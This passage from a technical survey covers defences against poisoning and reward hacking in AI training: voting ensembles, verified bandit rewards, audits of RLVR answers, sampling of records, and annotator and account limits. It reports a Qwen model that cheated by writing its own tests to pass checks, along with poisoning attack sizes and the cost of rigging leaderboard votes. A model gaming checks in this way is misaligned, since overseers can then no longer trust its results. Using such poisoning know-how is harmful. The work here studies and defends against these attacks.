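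The pair-by-pair approach of *When Human Preferences Flip* could in principle learn that the labels in a slice of the data are reversed, if the initial model already has the right preferences on that slice. Focusing Ni and Lai's objective on the worst 0.1 per cent of outcomes would make the penalty for flipped labels in their bound 1,000 times as large as it is for the ordinary average.

### Voting among separately trained models

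Partition-and-vote methods give a guarantee for each decision. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A fixed rule computed from a record's content, called a hash function, assigns it to a part, so an injected record can change only one model and therefore only one vote. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, an attacker who controls r votes cannot change the result as long as

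n₁ − r > n₂ + r

Suppose 100 models vote on whether to refuse a request, and 70 of them refuse. If an attacker changed 19 of those votes, refusal would still win by 51 to 49. So no 19 injected records could have changed the decision, whatever they contained and even if the request includes a trigger. If the models split 52 to 48 on another request, that decision would be certified against only one injected record. The same protection against flipped labels requires a hash function that ignores the label. Otherwise, a flip could move a record from one part of the training data to another and change two votes.

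Levine and Feizi introduced this method for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021). For at least half of the test images, they certified that injecting a limited number of training images would not change the classification. The limit was more than 500 images for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only nine for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. If the attacker could only flip labels, the limits were over 600 flips for MNIST and over 300 for CIFAR-10. The images stayed intact in that case, so every model could learn from all of them and only the labels had to be divided among the models.

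*COPA* (2022) extends the approach to reinforcement learning from recorded episodes. It certifies how many poisoned episodes a learner can tolerate before its action in a given state might change, or before its total reward might fall below a given level. Total reward is harder to certify, because one changed action can lead the learner to states it would not otherwise visit.

Voting requires too many models when an attack alters hundreds of records. Pathmanathan and colleagues' targeted attack poisoned about 212 of 42,537 preference pairs. Certifying a decision against 212 altered records requires a lead of more than 424 votes, so even a unanimous vote needs at least 425 models. Each would train on only about 100 pairs.

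Training need not take much more compute in total, since each model trains on only its own part of the data. But every decision would require running 425 models. The developer could save memory by training small sets of additional weights on top of one shared language model, but the vote would then not protect against poison in the shared model.

The certificate assumes that one poisoned record is enough to control a model's vote. With 100 models, 212 poisoned pairs would put about two in each model's share of the data, perhaps too few to teach any of them a backdoor. The vote might then resist the attack in practice, but the certificate would not guarantee it.

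Voting also works only when the models choose from a limited set of answers, and two language models rarely write the same paragraph. A developer could have them vote on each token, which would multiply the computation needed for every response. Alternatively, many reward models could vote on which of two responses is better, and the developer could train a single language model on the results, so users would need to run only one model. But the guarantee would extend to that model only if every comparison in its training was decided by a large enough majority, because a single changed comparison could alter everything the model learned afterwards.

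## Checking rewards and records against a trusted source

The learners in the previous section had to work with rewards that might all be false. Rangi and colleagues let a bandit verify some rewards through a channel the attacker cannot alter. A news site, for example, could check a click against a separate, protected record. The learner can then find the best arm even if the attacker falsifies every unverified reward, and the number of checks it needs grows only with log T.

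### How many checks a bandit needs

The simplest method is to verify every reward while exploring, choose an arm, and then ignore all later rewards, so that falsifying them has no effect. Suppose the news site uses active arm elimination to choose between headlines A and B, with click rates of 50 and 40 per cent. It expects a million visitors and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error. If the observed rates match the true ones, it drops B after showing each headline about 11,600 times. By then it has checked the rewards from about 23,200 visitors, or 2.3 per cent of the total, and lost about 1,160 clicks by showing B instead of A.

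In general, this method needs an expected number of checks of order log T/Δ² for each inferior arm, where Δ is that arm's gap to the best arm. Regret stays of order log T, as it would with no attacker.

A learner cannot keep regret to order log T with substantially fewer checks. An attacker can make the unverified rewards look the same whichever arm is best, so only the verified ones carry information. Each verified reward lowers the chance of a wrong choice by at most a roughly constant factor. A wrong choice adds regret proportional to T, so the learner must reduce its chance of error to about (log T)/T, which takes on the order of log T checks. Rangi and colleagues prove that if the number of checks grows more slowly, for example as (log T)^0.9, some attack makes regret grow faster than log T.

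### Secure-UCB step by step

Exploring first and committing later has a drawback: in an unlucky run, the learner may still be exploring when the run ends. Rangi and colleagues therefore also built checks into UCB. Their algorithm, Secure-UCB, works as follows:

1. The learner tries each arm once and verifies each reward.
2. In every later round, it picks the arm with the highest value of its average reward + √(400·log T / N), where N counts only the arm's verified rewards.
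3. It estimates the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. To be cautious, it takes the lowest plausible average for the leader and subtracts the highest plausible average of any rival, with margins of √(3·log T / N). If the result is negative, it sets the gap to 0.
4. If the picked arm's N is at most 1,200·log T / gap², the learner verifies the new reward and updates the arm's average and N. While the estimated gap is 0, this limit is infinite, so the learner verifies everything.
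5. Otherwise it skips the check, and leaves every average and count as it was.

Once the learner reaches step 5, the values it uses to choose an arm stop changing, so it keeps picking the same arm and skipping the check. With high probability, that arm is the best one. Ordinary UCB keeps returning to every arm, and each return gives an attacker another reward to falsify.

The constants are large. If headlines A, B and C have click rates of 50, 40 and 20 per cent and T is a million visitors, the limit in step 4 is at least 1.66 million checks of A, so the site would verify every click. With a billion visitors, it would stop after about 4 million checks, or 0.4 per cent of visitors, if the observed rates matched the true ones.

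### A fixed limit on checks

In these results, the learner can make more checks when the arms' average rewards are close, but a fixed budget prevents this. Suppose a learner with two arms has 10,000 checks, and the arms' average rewards differ by 0.0035. With 5,000 verified rewards from each arm, the random error in the estimated difference is about 0.01, so the learner can do little better than guess. If it guesses wrong, it loses 3.5 million in reward over a billion rounds. If all rewards had been genuine, it could have identified the better arm within about a million rounds and lost roughly 1,300.

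Rangi and colleagues prove that, with at most B checks and unlimited contamination, the worst-case regret of any learner is at least of order

T·√(K/B)

An ordinary bandit's worst-case regret, over all possible gaps, grows as √(K·T). The learner can match that rate only if the number of checks, B, grows in proportion to T. If each check counts as much as one unit of lost reward, the sum of regret and checks grows at least as fast as T^(2/3).

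The learner can do better when the attacker is limited. Secure-BARBAR adds checks to Gupta, Koren and Talwar's epoch-based algorithm. It spends B/K checks on each arm and records the average of the verified rewards. If the arm's average in a later epoch falls outside an allowed range around the verified average, the learner moves it to the nearest edge of that range. With 5,000 checks per arm and a 5 per cent chance of error, the range extends on either side of the verified average by about 0.02 plus a sixteenth of the gap estimated in the previous epoch.

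If the attacker has contamination of C and must choose the false rewards before the learner picks, regret is of order

K·min(C, T·√(K/B))

plus the usual logarithmic terms, leaving out further logarithmic factors. Without checks, no learner can keep the loss below order C. With two arms, 10,000 checks and a billion rounds, the checks begin to help once C passes about 14 million. This comparison ignores constants, and the ones in the proof are so large that the second limit only becomes informative with more than two quadrillion checks. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar result for an attacker who sees each pick first, but the learner must know C.

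### Checking some of a model's answers

In training on verifiable rewards, the equivalent of a verified reward is a stronger check of an answer that takes more resources. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers need such a check. Suppose a verifier passes two answers, one right and one wrong. If the right answer were wrong and the wrong one right, the verifier would issue the same rewards and training would leave the same records. Any alarm computed from those records alone must therefore go off equally often whether or not the verifier is passing wrong answers, and no correction based on them alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking right ones. An outside audit of some answers provides the missing information about which are right.

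The audits must also outweigh the false rewards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could pass by supplying its own tests. Passing earned 3.5 and failing 0.5, and an answer that an audit exposed as cheating got −2.5. If audits cover a random third of passing answers, cheating earns on average

3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.5

which is still more than an honest failure. In the experiment, random audits duly failed. Training started from a model that cheated in 24 per cent of its answers, and the table gives the rate in the last ten of 40 updates.

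| Passing answers audited | How Li and colleagues chose them | Answers that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| 33% | Single answers at random | 46–56% |
| 33% | Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| 33% | Groups with the fewest passes first | near 0 |
| 20% | Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.1–0.3% |
| 10% | Groups with the fewest passes first | 40–45% |

The order in which rewards are checked matters because, in GRPO, a false pass does the most damage when every other answer in its group fails. In a group of 16, a false pass has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, but 0.97 if it is one of eight passes.

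The penalty mattered as much. When answers exposed as cheats scored 0.5, like any other failure, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46 per cent. With a penalty of −2.5, the same selection rule cut it to 0.04 per cent. If cheats are the only answers in a group that pass, scoring them as ordinary failures makes all the scores equal, so the model learns nothing from the audit.

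Random audits can work if developers scale up the corrections to account for unchecked responses. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) predicts the true score of every response, verifies a random 5 per cent, and adjusts the scores of those by the prediction error divided by 0.05. A wrong answer with a predicted score of 1 then gets 1 if unchecked and −19 if checked, which averages to its true score of 0. In arithmetic training with an exploitable reward model, accuracy fell from 82 to 32 per cent without checks. With 5 per cent of responses checked, it reached 98 per cent, the same as with full verification.

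Such large, rare corrections make training noisier. On a second task, Li and colleagues found that such a correction also suppressed cheating, but the model's accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than that of a model trained with audits of low-pass groups. Their strong check was also reliable and used few resources, and cheating was common from the start. An auditor would find far fewer examples of a poisoned behaviour confined to one in a thousand answers.

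### Reading a random sample of records

A developer can also look for poison before training, by having a trusted person read some of the records. If each record has a 1 per cent chance of selection, the chance of finding at least one of p poisoned records is

1 − 0.99^p

This is 87 per cent for 200 poisoned records, the number used in several of the attacks on language models, and 92 per cent for the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining. It is 63 per cent for 100 records and 20 per cent for 22, the number of poisoned refusals that made a later attack on DPO more effective.

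The formula does not include the size of the data set, but that size determines how many records a developer has to check to cover a given share. One per cent of 10,000 records is 100, and one per cent of 10 million is 100,000. If 200 records are poisoned, a developer who can make only 100 checks has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of them among 10,000 records, and a 0.2 per cent chance among 10 million. Checking a fixed share gives about the same chance of detecting a given number of poisoned records in a data set of any size. A fixed number of checks gives about the same chance of detection only if the number of poisoned records grows in proportion to the data set.

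Finding one record also leaves the rest in place. On average, a 1 per cent sample contains two of the 200.

All of this assumes that the reader recognises a poisoned record on sight. A reader could plausibly recognise a harmful answer after an odd phrase, or the unusual prompts that Hillel and colleagues used to poison user feedback, if the prompt is shown along with the rating. A flipped preference label is much harder to recognise. Suppose honest annotators disagree with the reader on a quarter of pairs, and an attacker has flipped 200 labels out of 10,000. In a sample of 100, the reader would expect to disagree with 25 labels without the attack and 26 with it, a difference too small to detect when chance alone moves the count by about four either way.

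Guo and colleagues' attack did not change the verifier, so a reader who checked only whether rewards matched the reference answers would also approve all 200 poisoned tasks. To catch them, the reader would have to ask whether the developer wants a model to learn the behaviour each task rewards.

### Limits on contributors and on reward code

Other measures restrict what any one person can alter. Some depend on the fraction of poisoned data, others on absolute numbers.

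| Measure | What its protection depends on | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Several annotators per item | Fraction of annotators who are dishonest | Colluding annotators on the same items |
| Caps on each user | Number of accounts the attacker can get | Cheap accounts |
| Provenance records | Number of sources the poison came from | False labels from an approved source |
| Separate graders and task suppliers | Neither: one bad change can affect every task | Harmful tasks with a working verifier |
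| Review of reward changes | Neither, for the same reason | Changes that look reasonable |

Suppose 1 per cent of annotators always lie and the rest never make mistakes. With one annotator per pair, 1 per cent of labels are false. A majority vote among three annotators chosen at random cuts this to 0.03 per cent. In a data set of 42,537 pairs, false labels fall from 425 to about 13, at three times the labelling cost. Redundancy helps less where honest annotators disagree. If they are each wrong a quarter of the time, a majority of three is wrong on 16 per cent of pairs, and replacing one of them with a liar raises this to 44 per cent.

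A few trusted ratings can help even when most raters are dishonest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) groups raters who agree with one another, then compares each large group with a trusted manager's ratings of a few items. Without the manager's ratings, dishonest raters could copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but attach the scores to different items, and nobody could tell which group to believe. The number of items the manager must rate does not grow with the data set, but it does grow as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in the average quality of the selected items. To rule out a bad subset containing 0.1 per cent of the items, ε would have to be below 0.001, and the manager would have to rate millions of items.

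*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one annotator who misreports preferences can make some existing methods learn an almost arbitrarily bad policy, by exaggerating the importance of a feature that matters to nobody. The paper proposes fitting a separate reward model for each annotator and taking the median of each weight. If four annotators' weights for length are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1 and an attacker's is 10, the average is 1.84 but the median is −0.2. The method needs a lot of data from every annotator. Ignoring constants, its error bound includes the term k·√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators, d the number of features and n the number of labels per annotator. With 100 annotators and 4,096 features, each annotator would have to provide about 41 million labels to bring that term down to 1.

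Simple limits on accounts are more practical, and Chatbot Arena offers some evidence about them. On this website, users compare answers from two unnamed language models, and their votes determine a public ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks with about 1.7 million real votes. Moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 false votes. The attacker also had to submit many prompts while waiting for the right model to appear, 18,000 of them to lift the fifth-placed model to fourth. The paper gives the attacker's cost as

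(prompts / limit per account) × price of an account + prompts × price of a prompt + set-up

Without defences, the attack costs little more than the set-up, about $440. A limit of 100 prompts per account would require the attacker to obtain 180 accounts, so its effect depends on how hard accounts are to open. If the site also ignored repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost the attacker around $2.20, or about $40,000 in total. The paper concludes that such measures raise the cost substantially but cannot stop an attacker with enough money to hire real people. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), which shifted rankings with hundreds of votes, also found that existing defences need strengthening. Chatbot Arena said it knew of no actual attempts.

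The votes in these simulations changed a ranking, but the same arithmetic applies to ratings used to train a model. An attacker who needs 100 poisoned ratings and can submit only ten per account needs ten accounts, however many honest users there are.

Provenance records show where each record came from and whether anyone has changed it since. *AI Data Security*, issued in May 2025 by the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI with international partners, recommends digital signatures, provenance tracking and secure storage for training data. Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* lists a cryptographically signed provenance database and checksums among the guidance's ten actions. A checksum would reveal that an insider edited a label after the annotator submitted it, but not that the annotator submitted a false label. Provenance also makes random checks more useful. If one supplier delivered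 all 200 poisoned records in a batch of 1,000, finding one justifies reading the other 999, but finding one would not help locate the rest if they came from 200 different accounts.

Large companies have difficulty keeping track of contributors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human-feedback platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. Outside vendors vetted these people, often with weak screening. The concern was that contractors could misuse the models, not that they might submit false labels, but the same screening determines who can supply feedback.

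Keeping reward code separate from task suppliers limits the damage a supplier can do, but Guo and colleagues' attack worked despite that separation. Reviewing reward changes has a mixed record. OpenAI's review did not catch GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic took a stricter step, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them, and kept some paused until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic introduced the classifier to catch misbehaving models, and does not say how many faulty or poisoned rewards the review found.

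According to a news item on Webull, an investment platform, the written reasoning of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7 per cent of episodes, and Anthropic's new controls are meant to keep the rate below 0.1 per cent. With the random check that Redwood Research proposed, a reader would need about 110 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak at a rate of 2.7 per cent, and about 3,000 at a rate of 0.1 per cent.
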